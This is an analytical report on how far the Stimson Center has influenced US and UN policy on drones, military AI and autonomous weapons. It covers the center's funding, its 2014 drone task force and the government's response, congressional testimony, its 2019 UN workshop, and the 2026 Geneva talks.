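# The Stimson Center's influence on AI and military technology policy

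## The Stimson Center among Washington think tanks, and how to judge its influence

The Stimson Center is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on international security and global governance. A think tank researches public policy and tries to influence it through reports, meetings, the press and advice to officials. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, who had worked on arms control in the Carter administration, founded the center in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. It is named after Henry L. Stimson, secretary of war under Presidents Taft and Franklin Roosevelt and secretary of state under Hoover.

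The founders worked on nuclear weapons and the agreements that limit them. Krepon spent much of his career promoting confidence-building measures between India and Pakistan, which are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of missile tests, meant to lower the risk of war by mistake. The centre later took up UN peacekeeping, the arms trade, North Korea, fisheries and the rivers of Southeast Asia. Its research is now divided into regional programmes and four subject areas: trade and technology, defence and grand strategy, governance and the protection of civilians, and the environment. Artificial intelligence is a later addition and one of several topics under trade and technology. Stimson's writing on it touches on military AI (any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics to the choice of targets), autonomous weapons (which, once activated, can select and attack targets without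 further human action), and the effect of both on nuclear risk. The amount of this writing, and of the older work on drones and nuclear dialogue, does not show how far it has changed what governments do.

Brian Finlay, president since October 2015, died on June 3, 2026, aged 53. Rachel Stohl, an arms trade specialist who had been running the research programmes, became acting president, and the centre had not announced a permanent successor by early December. *Stimson Remembers the Life and Legacy of President and CEO Brian Finlay* (2026) credits Finlay with quadrupling the centre's size. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center* page show that its finances roughly tripled, with revenue rising from $4.7 million in 2015 to $14.9 million in 2024 and spending from $4.9 million to $13.7 million. The centre may have been counting staff, or including 2025.

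### Where the money comes from

A single year's revenue can mislead because the Stimson Center books a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits it, according to its *Funding & Finances* page. This probably explains why revenue fell by $3.3 million between 2018 and 2019 while spending rose. The same caution applies to 2024, when government grants more than doubled to $5.3 million, or 36% of revenue, according to Impala's *The Henry L Stimson Center*, a digest of the tax filing. Yet the centre spent only $1.51 million of US federal awards that year, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366884* (2025). The rest of the grant money presumably came from foreign governments, or from US commitments that Stimson will spend later.

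InfluenceWatch's *Henry L. Stimson Center* reports the centre's own breakdown of its funding: about 45% from foundations, 18% from foreign governments, 17% from the US government, 12% from companies and under 5% from individuals. InfluenceWatch dates these shares to 2023, but the revenue total it gives with them is within $1,000 of the one in the 2022 tax filing, so the shares may be for 2022.

The Stimson Center's *2022 Donors and Funders* (2024) lists donors and the amounts they gave. The largest entry is $1.28 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains nuclear warheads and works against proliferation. Stand Together, formerly the Charles Koch Institute, gave $900,000, the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund $730,000, Canada's foreign ministry $549,000 and the Walton Family Foundation $420,000. The list adds up to $8.25 million,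 which almost exactly matches the contributions in that year's tax filing. It therefore seems to leave out a further $4.6 million of programme income. Most of that came from contract work, for which a reader would most want to know the client. More recently, the MacArthur Foundation's *Stimson Center* page records $500,000 over two years from 2025, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Henry L. Stimson Center* page lists a two-year grant from March 2025 for a project on Russia.

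### Three other think tanks

Three other organisations are useful to compare with the Stimson Center. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, in 2007, and both later held senior posts in the Pentagon or the State Department. The Brookings Institution, which dates from 1916, covers nearly all of public policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to study AI and related technologies.

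The donation figures below come from the *Think Tank Funding Tracker*, a database built by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout at the Quincy Institute. They cover gifts since 2019 and are minimums, because many think tanks disclose gifts only as ranges. For Brookings' size, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) gives operating revenue of more than $94 million, over seven times Stimson's revenue in 2022. The last two rows are broad generalisations that don't fit every scholar.

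| | Stimson | CNAS | Brookings | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $14.9m revenue (2024) | Far closer to Stimson than to Brookings | Over $94m revenue (2022) | $55m founding grant over five years |
| Foreign governments | $15.7m | $3.2m | $18.5m | Not listed |
| Pentagon contractors | $1.7m | $8.1m | $3.9m | Not listed |
| US government | $9.1m | $4.9m | Under $2.7m | Not listed |
| AI specialists | One job title names AI | A standing technology and security programme | An AI initiative among many programmes | Most of the research staff |
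| Main audience | Diplomats, UN bodies, Congress | Pentagon, Congress, White House | Officials, press and scholars generally | Officials and congressional staff who want technical evidence |
| Usual view of military AI | Restraint, openness and shared international rules | Adopt it quickly, with safeguards, to stay ahead of China | No single line; much interest in US-China talks | Adopt it after testing; watch for unreliable systems and over-trusting operators |

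The staffing entry for Stimson is based on the Stimson Center's *Our Staff* page as of April 2026. None of the 35 people on the senior research team had AI in their title, though one led a programme on "converging technology" and another directed the cyber programme. The only title on the page that mentioned AI belonged to a research analyst on the Responsible AI Fellowship, which Microsoft funds. Titles undercount the staff who work on the subject, since many are simply "Senior Fellow" and some of those fellows write about drones and autonomy. Even so, Stimson has fewer AI specialists than CSET, and its influence on military AI is more likely to come through arms control and diplomacy than through technical work.

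### What funders might gain

The best-documented case concerns CNAS and drones. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* recounts how the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 in 2016 for a study of drone exports. Flournoy, then chief executive, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. CNAS later published a report arguing that American reluctance to sell drones was driving buyers to China, with the UAE as one example. The UAE stood to gain from this argument because it wanted the aircraft. But many people in Washington already held the same view, so the correspondence does not settle whether CNAS's analysts would have reached a different conclusion without the money.

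CNAS's larger exposure is to defense contractors. It took $1.42 million from them in 2024, the second-highest amount among think tanks that disclose their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. Companies that sell military software and aircraft benefit when respected analysts urge the Pentagon to buy faster.

Like the drone study, some of Stimson's work has suited its funders. Between 2011 and 2014, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns to cut the federal deficit, gave Stimson three grants worth $1.14 million for work on an alternative defence strategy, according to the foundation's *Henry L. Stimson Center* page. The resulting report found that the United States could defend itself well on a significantly smaller budget. Stand Together has long favoured a less interventionist foreign policy, and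 its $900,000 went to a Stimson programme that argues for one.

Government funding raises a bigger question than contractor funding. If the tracker's totals cover the same years as the tax filings from 2019 to 2024, foreign governments supplied over a fifth of Stimson's revenue and Pentagon contractors between 2% and 3%. Japanese ministries and companies pay for much of the Japan programme and gain a friendly forum in Washington. In 2022 three American bodies with nuclear or defence duties, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Sandia National Laboratories, gave the South Asia programme about $1.76 million. In return, they may gain contact with Indian and Pakistani strategists whom serving officials find harder to meet. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, gave the Japan programme $10,000 in 2022. That sum is too small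 to explain much, but readers of Stimson's drone work should know about it. A Lockheed Martin vice president also sits on Stimson's board.

Brookings depends less on any single donor because it is so large, but Qatar once funded a Brookings centre in Doha. CSET has been more exposed to a single donor, because its founding grant came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose main concerns include catastrophic risks from AI. The grant kept CSET independent of contractors and foreign ministries, but one donor's priorities shaped its research agenda from the start. Quincy also has a stake, because it argues for military restraint and Koch money helped to launch it.

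Disclosure makes this kind of scrutiny possible, but the Quincy Institute found that 18 of the top 50 American think tanks reveal no donors. Stimson publishes its donors yearly, and its *Funding Policy* (2024) rules out money from anyone who tries to control the center's methods or restrict whom it talks to. Stimson's own managers check compliance, so the policy's effectiveness depends largely on their willingness to turn down grants.

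### How a think tank can matter

Testimony is the most visible route to influence. A witness invited by a congressional committee submits a written statement for the record, and a member may take a question or a clause from it. Stimson staff testified to the House Armed Services Committee in 2025. However, committees hear many witnesses, and the member who invites a witness often already agrees with them.

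A think tank can convene a task force of former generals, officials and lawyers from both parties to give its recommendations weight that its own staff could not. Stimson's best-known example is its 2014 task force on drones. A think tank can also draft text for a bill, a directive or a UN resolution. Drafting leaves the clearest evidence of influence because anyone can compare the draft with the official text.

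Convening leaves the least evidence of influence because much of it is private. Some of it is Track 2 dialogue, in which non-officials from different countries talk about matters their governments find hard to discuss. Brookings has run such talks on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing. If an idea from a private meeting reaches a ministry, the people who passed it on may have promised not to say so.

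Another possible sign of influence is staff who enter government. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, went to the White House in 2021. Paul Scharre, the best-known CNAS writer on autonomous weapons, moved in the other direction, from the Pentagon, where he had led the group that drafted its 2012 directive on those weapons. Carlos Del Toro sat on Stimson's board before becoming secretary of the Navy in 2021. A board seat is weak evidence that someone used Stimson's research in office, and even a former researcher may have held the same opinions before joining a think tank.

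### A test for influence

Think tanks tend to report what they produced. The Stimson Center's *2025 in Focus* (2025) counts 486 publications, 84 public events and over 27,000 media hits, and in it Finlay defies anyone to name another think tank with "as direct a line" from work to impact. Influence, in the sense that matters for the cases that follow, is a difference the work made to a decision. Four questions help to find it:

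1. Did Stimson make the proposal before the decision?
2. Does the decision resemble the proposal in detail?
3. Did officials credit Stimson?
4. Does something else explain the decision as well?

Timing can rule out influence but can't establish it. Similarity between a think tank's paper and a government text is stronger evidence, provided the shared detail is distinctive. Dozens of groups call for human control over weapons, so a government statement supporting it is not evidence that any particular group had influence, but an unusual definition or reporting deadline that appears in both texts is hard to attribute to chance. Credit from officials is useful, but it can overstate influence, because ministers thank their hosts out of courtesy, or understate it, because they seldom say publicly that an idea came from outside.

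Most claims of influence weaken when checked against other explanations. Other organisations may have made the same proposal, or the government may already have been moving in that direction. An agency may also have paid for the study, in which case the Stimson report can simply repeat the agency's own idea.

Stimson's work on mining, outside the AI field, shows what evidence of influence can look like. In November 2025 the centre released data mapping more than 2,400 unregulated mining sites in mainland Southeast Asia. According to the centre's review, this prompted Cambodia's environment ministry to order a nationwide mining audit. Influence is plausible because the audit followed the data and dealt with the same subject, but the review includes no statement from the ministry about why it acted, so influence is not established. The review offers much less evidence on AI and nuclear risk.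 There the centre mentions two publications that "provided new frameworks for policymakers" but names no policymaker who used them.

The test suits dated, written decisions, but it will miss a slow change in what officials consider sensible, or advice that stopped something from happening. When dialogue is confidential, the lack of a record is weak evidence that it had no effect, but it is no reason to assume that it had one.

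Rankings are not enough to answer any of the four questions. The University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index placed Stimson tenth in the United States in 2020. Its compilers asked think-tank staff, academics, journalists, donors and officials for nominations and votes, so the result measured reputation among people who follow think tanks. The index did not identify a policy decision whose timing could be checked or a policy text that could be compared with Stimson's work. It also graded the whole organisation, including its work on fisheries and peacekeeping, and the 2020 ranking predates the AI fellowship by about three years.

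Awards have similar limits as evidence of influence. Stimson won the MacArthur Foundation's award for creative and effective institutions in 2013, but the foundation was not a fully detached judge because it also funded the centre. According to the foundation's *Stimson Center* page, it gave the centre $15.7 million through 38 grants between 1990 and 2023, including the award itself. Stimson's five-star rating from Transparify is for disclosing its donors rather than for its influence.

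## Drone policy and testimony to Congress

Stimson's best-documented attempt to change American policy on a military technology is its 2014 task force on drones, which are uncrewed aircraft. Remote pilots fly most of the armed ones. The government later did several things the task force had asked for, so the case suits the four-question test. The task force chose to leave autonomous weapons for "a possible future report", which limits the case's relevance to AI.

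### The task force and its argument

In a May 2013 speech, President Obama defended drone strikes on suspected terrorists and promised to consider proposals for tighter oversight. Stimson responded by setting up a ten-member panel, which worked for a year. Its chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had run US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who had advised the Pentagon's policy chief. The other members included a former general counsel of the CIA, a former deputy director of its counterterrorism centre, the State Department's former chief lawyer and a retired general then at CNAS. Rachel Stohl directed the project. Three working groups supported the panel, covering military usefulness and economics, ethics and law, and export controls. Each group wrote a background report with its own recommendations, according to the Stimson Center's *Export Controls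 and Regulatory Challenges*.

The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014) rejected several common criticisms of drones. The task force members wrote that less than 1% of the Pentagon's 8,000 or so drones carried weapons at any given time. They did not think that strikes killed a disproportionate number of civilians, and they disagreed with critics who called the strikes illegal. But they worried about how easy drones had made it to kill people in countries where the United States was not at war.

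Members of Stimson's drone task force described a "slippery slope" leading to continual or wider wars. A drone strike is cheap and puts no American pilot at risk, so officials may approve attacks on people they would not have thought worth a commando raid. The country being flown over may be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, which could start a cycle of retaliation. Strikes also do nothing to settle the local conflicts that produce militants, so the threat persists and politicians face pressure to keep striking. Other countries then copy the practice. The members imagined Russia killing opponents of its annexation of Crimea and refusing to show its evidence, on the same grounds that American officials had given.

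The evidence for the first step was suggestive. The members cited a Cornell scholar's finding that drones had carried out about 98% of an estimated 465 American targeted killings away from battlefields since 2002. This shows that drones were the preferred weapon, but not that there would have been fewer killings without them. The members said only that they doubted there would have been nearly as many. Strikes had also already peaked, in Pakistan in 2010 and in Yemen in 2012, which does not look like a steady increase. The longer record fits the argument better. The Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018) cited the New America think tank's counts of strikes outside the main war zones. George W. Bush authorised 49, Obama more than 550 in eight years, and Donald Trump at least 80 in his first year.

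The table sets the eight recommendations beside the grades that Stimson gave the government in February 2016 and what the government did.

| Recommendation, June 2014 | Grade, February 2016 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Review the costs and benefits of drone strikes | Unknown | No public review; Stimson asked again in 2018 |
| Acknowledge strikes, publish casualty figures and explain the legal basis | D | Figures and an executive order in July 2016; a legal report that December |
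| Move strikes from the CIA to the military | D | Considered a joint command in 2015; reportedly considered a wider CIA role under Trump |
| Create an independent commission to review strikes | F | No commission |
| Develop international norms for lethal force outside battlefields | D | A joint declaration on drone exports and use in October 2016 |
| Plan drone research and study the implications of autonomous weapons | Unknown | No known result |
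| Reform export controls and aviation rules | C | A new export policy in February 2015, loosened from 2018 |
| Speed up the admission of civilian drones to US airspace | C | Rules for small commercial drones in June 2016 |

The Stimson Center's *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016) lists twelve grades, because Stimson also marked four parts of these recommendations separately. There were three Cs, three Ds, three Fs and three "unknowns". The Fs, which meant no discernible progress, were for oversight, publishing information about strikes, and explaining the legal basis. An A would have meant full implementation.

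Stimson graded the government on how closely policy matched the proposals of Stimson's task force, using only public information. A C therefore does not mean that the task force caused the progress. In its eighth recommendation, for instance, the task force asked the Federal Aviation Administration to meet a deadline that Congress had already written into law.

### Testing the claims of influence

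The export policy of February 2015 came eight months after the report, but Stimson probably had little influence on it. The task force acknowledged in its report that officials were already close to finishing a review of drone exports. It had asked them to spell out when the United States would make exceptions to the "presumption of denial". Under this rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries, members normally refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to the Stimson Center, Stohl wrote in *Lawfare* a year after the policy came out that it did not make those exceptions clear or separate military drones from commercial ones. The policy's most distinctive feature was a list of four principles of proper use that buyers had to accept, and the task force's export recommendation contained no such list.

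Casualty reporting is a better case for the center's influence. In July 2016 Obama signed Executive Order 13732, which required an annual public count of strikes outside war zones and of the combatants and civilians they killed. The director of national intelligence released the first figures the same day, reporting that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The task force had quoted an outside estimate of 416 to 951 civilian deaths in Pakistan alone, over a somewhat longer period.

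The task force's proposal came before the order, and both covered the number of strikes, the number of people killed and how many of them were civilians. The task force had also asked for the general location of strikes, the victims' affiliations, the names of dead civilians, and separate totals for the CIA and the military, none of which the order required. The government adopted the obvious parts, which human rights groups had been demanding for years.

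Other events may also explain the White House's decision to publish figures on drone strikes. Obama had promised more openness before the task force existed. In 2013 Congress had required the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees after each strike outside Afghanistan. In early 2015 a strike killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, which made secrecy harder to defend. The report card is an especially unlikely cause, because the White House announced the decision on March 7, 2016, only 13 days after Stimson released the grades. A decision involving the CIA and the Pentagon would normally take much longer.

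The Stimson Center credited its "continued spotlight" with the adoption of greater transparency. It made the claim in a notice about being shortlisted for *Prospect* magazine's think tank awards, and the notice quoted no official. The task force's senior members may well have helped, but the public record doesn't show how much of the change was due to them.

In February 2016, Stimson urged six steps, the first of which was to publish the Presidential Policy Guidance, the classified 2013 rules for strikes outside war zones. The government released a redacted version within six months. Stimson's 2018 action plan attributes the release to litigation by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the timing and the match with Stimson's recommendation are not enough to show that Stimson influenced it.

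The legal report of December 2016 matches a Stimson request more closely. The task force had wanted a detailed public account of the legal basis for targeted killing, and the report, published shortly before the administration left office, described the administration's legal and policy framework. The task force may plausibly have influenced it, though the ACLU and others had pressed for the same thing. The joint declaration of October 2016 matches less well because it dealt with the export of armed drones and their later use, while the task force had asked for rules on when any state may use lethal force outside a battlefield. The declaration also drew on the administration's own export policy.

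Obama did not create the independent commission that the task force proposed. Because the task force had described the commission's membership, staff, access to documents and power to examine past strikes, the commission would have been the easiest success to trace.

### How much lasted

Most of these gains depended on the president. In October 2017 Stohl met National Security Council staff to learn about the new administration's plans. Six months later Trump loosened the export policy. Manufacturers could now sell armed drones directly to foreign governments, unarmed drones with laser designators no longer faced special scrutiny, and closer monitoring of buyers became optional. Allies and the defence industry had complained that the old rules held American companies back.

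Stimson's action plan followed in June 2018, with 14 recommendations for the administration and five for Congress. It called for written assurances from buyers, investigation of disputed strikes, and disclosure of the number and location of strikes. Stimson also asked Trump to keep every requirement of Obama's executive order, but nine months later he revoked its annual reporting requirement. The government also loosened export rules. In 2020 the administration exempted slower drones, including the Reaper, from the presumption of denial, and in 2025 the State Department began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft.

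In the defence authorisation act for 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations, and that requirement survived Trump's 2019 decision. It did not cover the CIA, a gap that the action plan had called on Congress to close. No evidence has emerged that the legislators who wrote the provision relied on Stimson.

### Was the panel too gentle?

Some critics thought the task force had asked for too little. Laurie Calhoun (2016), a philosopher who regards targeted killing as assassination, called its report "rather gentle on the drone warriors" in *EPIC FAIL*, written for Antiwar.com. She objected that the panel had accepted the government's right to carry out such killings. She also wrote that some members had been involved in the drone industry, and that the government had commissioned the panel and selected the authors to assess its own programme.

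Calhoun's claim about commissioning appears to be wrong. The Stimson Center's *High-Level National Security Experts Release Comprehensive Recommendations On Obama Administration's Drone Policy* (2014) says that the centre convened the panel itself in response to Obama's speech. Calhoun gave no source, and may have read the president's call for ideas as a commission. The government did help, since Air Force staff briefed the project on how they used drones. But the one outside supporter Stohl thanked by name in 2018 worked at the Open Society Foundations, which have often criticised drone strikes.

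The charge of industry ties is better supported. Calhoun named no member or company, and the 2014 report lists no affiliations with drone manufacturers. But three members were at large corporate law firms, whose clients the report does not list, and Stimson said that defence industry representatives had taken part in the study. One of the task force's recommendations, to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burdens" on American drone makers, suited the industry. Defense Daily described the task force's export proposals as a way to avoid the kind of controversies that had cost the satellite industry billions. CNAS's later study, which the United Arab Emirates paid for, went further in arguing for exports.

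Every member had worked in the executive branch, and they wrote of their "great respect" for the officials who chose targets. Their background probably made them less willing to question the programme's existence, but it also made their doubts harder for officials to dismiss. The *Guardian* journalist Spencer Ackerman thought the report indicated "a shift in elite consensus". That is not quite a claim of influence, since the report may have reflected a shift that was already under way.

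### Stimson before Congress

Web searches for Stohl, Yun Sun, Dan Grazier and Kelly Grieco found no Stimson testimony on drones, autonomous weapons or AI. Sun directs the centre's China programme, and Grazier and Grieco write on the US military. The searches did not cover Brian Finlay or the full records on congress.gov and govinfo, so they may have missed a hearing. Stimson staff appeared before the House Armed Services Committee in 2025, but nothing found so far links that appearance to these subjects.

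Brooks testified about drones to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in April 2013. She spoke for herself, a month before the speech that led Stimson to create the task force, so her testimony is not part of the centre's record. It may, however, have made her an obvious choice to chair the task force.

The testimony that turned up is on older Stimson subjects. Michael Krepon, the centre's co-founder, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the treaty banning nuclear tests, according to the Stimson Center. The Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 and has not approved it since. Sun seems to have appeared at least twice before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. The commission's site has two biographies of her, the later one titled *Yun Sun* (2022). Both describe her as a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, and neither mentions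 AI or weapons.

Experts can also reach Congress outside hearings. According to the Stimson Center, Stohl was one of two experts at a discussion with congressional staff about arms sales, a broader subject than drones. The staff asked why Congress finds it so hard to stop a sale. Such a discussion can matter more than five minutes of testimony because staff draft the bills.

Other think tanks have a clearer record of testimony on AI. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023 at a hearing on AI and the national interest. Helen Toner, also of CSET, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 about oversight of AI companies. Makada Henry-Nickie of Brookings testified to a House task force in February 2020 about bias in financial algorithms. None of these hearings was mainly about weapons, so the gap between Stimson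 and the other two think tanks, CSET and Brookings, is narrower on military AI than on AI in general.

CNAS and Brookings have done work closer to Stimson's. Peter Singer of Brookings testified at a House hearing on uncrewed systems in March 2010, four years before Stimson's report. In *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare*, Scharre (2018) of CNAS told the House Armed Services Committee that American forces were not ready for the threats they faced. A few months later he was a member of the study group behind Stimson's action plan.

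Congressional committees have not always called think tanks to testify about drones. All four witnesses at a July 2025 House subcommittee hearing on what drone warfare abroad meant for security at home came from industry, according to the witness list printed with Feddersen (2025) in *Surveillance, Sabotage, and Strikes*. The three witnesses in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the American small drone industrial base* (2026) all came from the Pentagon. Stimson's absence from these two hearings is therefore weak evidence about its standing.

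### Pentagon autonomy since 2025

Stimson's recent work on the Pentagon's drones and AI is mostly sceptical commentary, without a panel or a list of demands. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, which introduces an article in *Lawfare*, criticises proposals to speed up military buying. It warns that the Pentagon would be less able to judge whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible or whether the product suits its needs. Some lawmakers presented the proposals as a way to "unleash innovation", and the defence industry broadly supported them. Congress adopted much of the overhaul in the defence authorisation act for 2026.

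Grazier runs the National Security Reform Program, which opposes what it sees as wasteful defence spending. In June 2026 he argued that airpower appeals to politicians because it lets them look warlike without sending ground troops, and that this lowers the threshold for entering a war, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. His argument resembles the task force's from 2014, though he was discussing aircraft such as the B-21 bomber. Grieco, who shared a prize for a paper on whether drones can coerce an enemy, has focused on military effectiveness. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *All About Air Power*, she discussed how cheap drones had exposed American weaknesses in the war with Iran. Her work could equally support buying more drones or exercising restraint.

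Meanwhile, the Pentagon has expanded its plans for autonomous weapons. Its 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

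Some of the new debate is about definitions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposed in *Defining Autonomy* that targeting software should itself count as a weapon system. Stimson has made no known proposal of this kind, and no known bill, committee report or statement by a member of Congress draws on its recent work on Pentagon drones or AI.

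## Military AI at the United Nations and the criticism of multilateralism

In August 2019, Stimson held a two-day workshop on military AI at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a policy organisation based in Iowa. Experts from member states, industry, universities and research institutes took part. The Swiss government paid for the project.

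### The 2019 workshop

The resulting collection, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has a foreword signed by Brian Finlay and a summary by Melanie Sisson, then a nonresident fellow at Stimson. Contributors from outside Stimson wrote all three main papers. Paul Scharre of CNAS gave an American view, Vadim Kozyulin a Russian one, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association a Chinese one. Stimson mainly brought the contributors together and reported what they said.

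Scharre compared AI to electricity rather than to a particular weapon. Armed forces will use it for logistics, personnel and training as well as for fighting, and most of these uses did not alarm him. He worried that AI systems can fail suddenly in unfamiliar conditions, and that armies can't reproduce wartime conditions in peacetime. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day, but no army can collect comparable data on war. Putting a person in charge is only a partial remedy because people tend to trust machines too much. In 2003, human-supervised American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

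Even a system that worked perfectly could start a war its owners didn't want, because they have to decide in advance what it may do. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders resolved to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane, but changed their minds when it happened, whereas a machine with those orders would have attacked. Scharre also pointed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause the American stock market to fall nearly 10% in minutes. Exchanges now suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but nobody can suspend fighting between two hostile armies in the same way.

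Scharre concluded that a "flash war" would benefit no one. The Chinese paper, which the Stanley Center (2020) also published, predicted such wars once hypersonic missiles and swarms arrive, when fighting between autonomous systems "might be the only way out".

Scharre thought arms control over AI as a whole was about as realistic as arms control over industrialisation, though states might limit particular uses. He put more faith in testing and human control. According to Jennifer Spindel's introduction to the papers, he and Kozyulin both wanted more research on possible treaty rules. Wu Jinhuai, who Spindel says wrote the Chinese paper, noted that there were already more than 40 proposals for AI ethics guidelines and preferred a few practical principles.

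Sisson reported that participants generally agreed governments would need to combine several methods, including self-regulation, confidence-building measures and agreements between states. Their practical suggestions were modest: common terms, test protocols, better training for engineers and officials, and a place for companies on the committees that review new weapons. They disagreed about whether existing international law was sufficient, and the summary contains no call for a treaty.

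Some later UN work resembles the workshop. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI from states, industry and others, according to Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The workshop had also looked beyond autonomous weapons and included companies. But Secretary-General António Guterres had already asked for dialogue among governments, civil society and the private sector in his 2018 disarmament agenda, which Sisson cited as background to the workshop. The UN may therefore have given Stimson the idea rather than the reverse. Because the disarmament office co-organised the workshop, its staff could also have carried ideas from it into UN documents without Stimson's help. A UN text recommending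 company seats on weapons-review committees would be better evidence of Stimson's influence, since that proposal is unusual.

### Moodie and Zhang's brief

Three years later, Stimson published a more direct argument for multilateralism, the view that many states should handle a problem together through shared rules and institutions such as the UN. Michael Moodie and Jerry Zhang wrote the paper, *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment* (2022), for a research network that Stimson runs with three partners. Moodie, a distinguished fellow at Stimson, had held senior posts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and elsewhere. Zhang was a master's student who had interned at the centre.

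The brief discusses autonomous weapons in only a few sentences. Moodie and Zhang warned that without a multilateral agreement on weapons that use advanced technology, competition could worsen and wars could become more destructive. Their recommendations covered arms control in general. They said the United States should begin with crisis management and confidence-building with China and leave treaties for later, and that smaller states, scientists, companies and campaign groups should have a larger role. As a model for industry, they cited chemical manufacturers, who had helped governments work out how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention while protecting confidential information.

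The brief also asks whether governments rely too much on unanimous decisions and legally binding treaties, but it offers no plan. It has no draft rule, definition of an autonomous weapon or deadline that a reader could look for in an official text.

Air & Space Forces Magazine covered the brief in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, which also reported that the United States had become one of 70 countries calling for "appropriate rules and measures" on autonomous weapons. The countries delivered their statement on October 21, 2022, ten days before Stimson published the brief, so its publication did not prompt the statement.

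Stimson lets its writers disagree about the UN, and the network's briefs carry a notice that they give their authors' views. Sisson's summary presents the UN as a useful place to talk and gives nearly as much space to the benefits of military AI as to its risks. Moodie and Zhang wanted new agreements and were more willing to proceed without countries that refused. Dan Grazier and Kelly Grieco have written about US defense policy rather than international negotiations, focusing on what the Pentagon should buy and how it should fight.

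### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Guterres wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. They missed that target on November 21, when a review conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

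Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Support was broad midway through the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal, marking it as unsettled. On Friday a "framework protocol" replaced the protocol. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though no longer necessarily a binding one. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

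Lex International, which published Magnus Løvold's account, campaigns for a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives the same outcome and also describes Russia as leading the obstruction. Neither account mentions Stimson, but this is weak evidence about its influence because both focus on diplomats and campaigners.

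The General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was far more than had ever been likely to agree on a treaty in Geneva. On October 30, the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted another resolution that sets up talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States have not yet agreed what those talks should produce, according to SIPRI. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, covers only non-military AI.

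The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has also opened a centre on AI, peace and security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped fund it. UNIDIR planned to launch a forum there in October for governments, companies and researchers. It is also writing voluntary guidelines for industry. The forum's mix of members resembles that of the 2019 workshop, but so does the mix at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which have brought governments and companies together since 2023.

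### The fellowship with Microsoft

Stimson's Responsible AI Fellowship is a partnership with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which pays for it. The fellows are specialists who study the effects of AI in developing countries. Stimson says they receive a stipend and meet online to compare practices and propose technical or regulatory solutions. It said it would publish videos by the fellows and summaries of their discussions.

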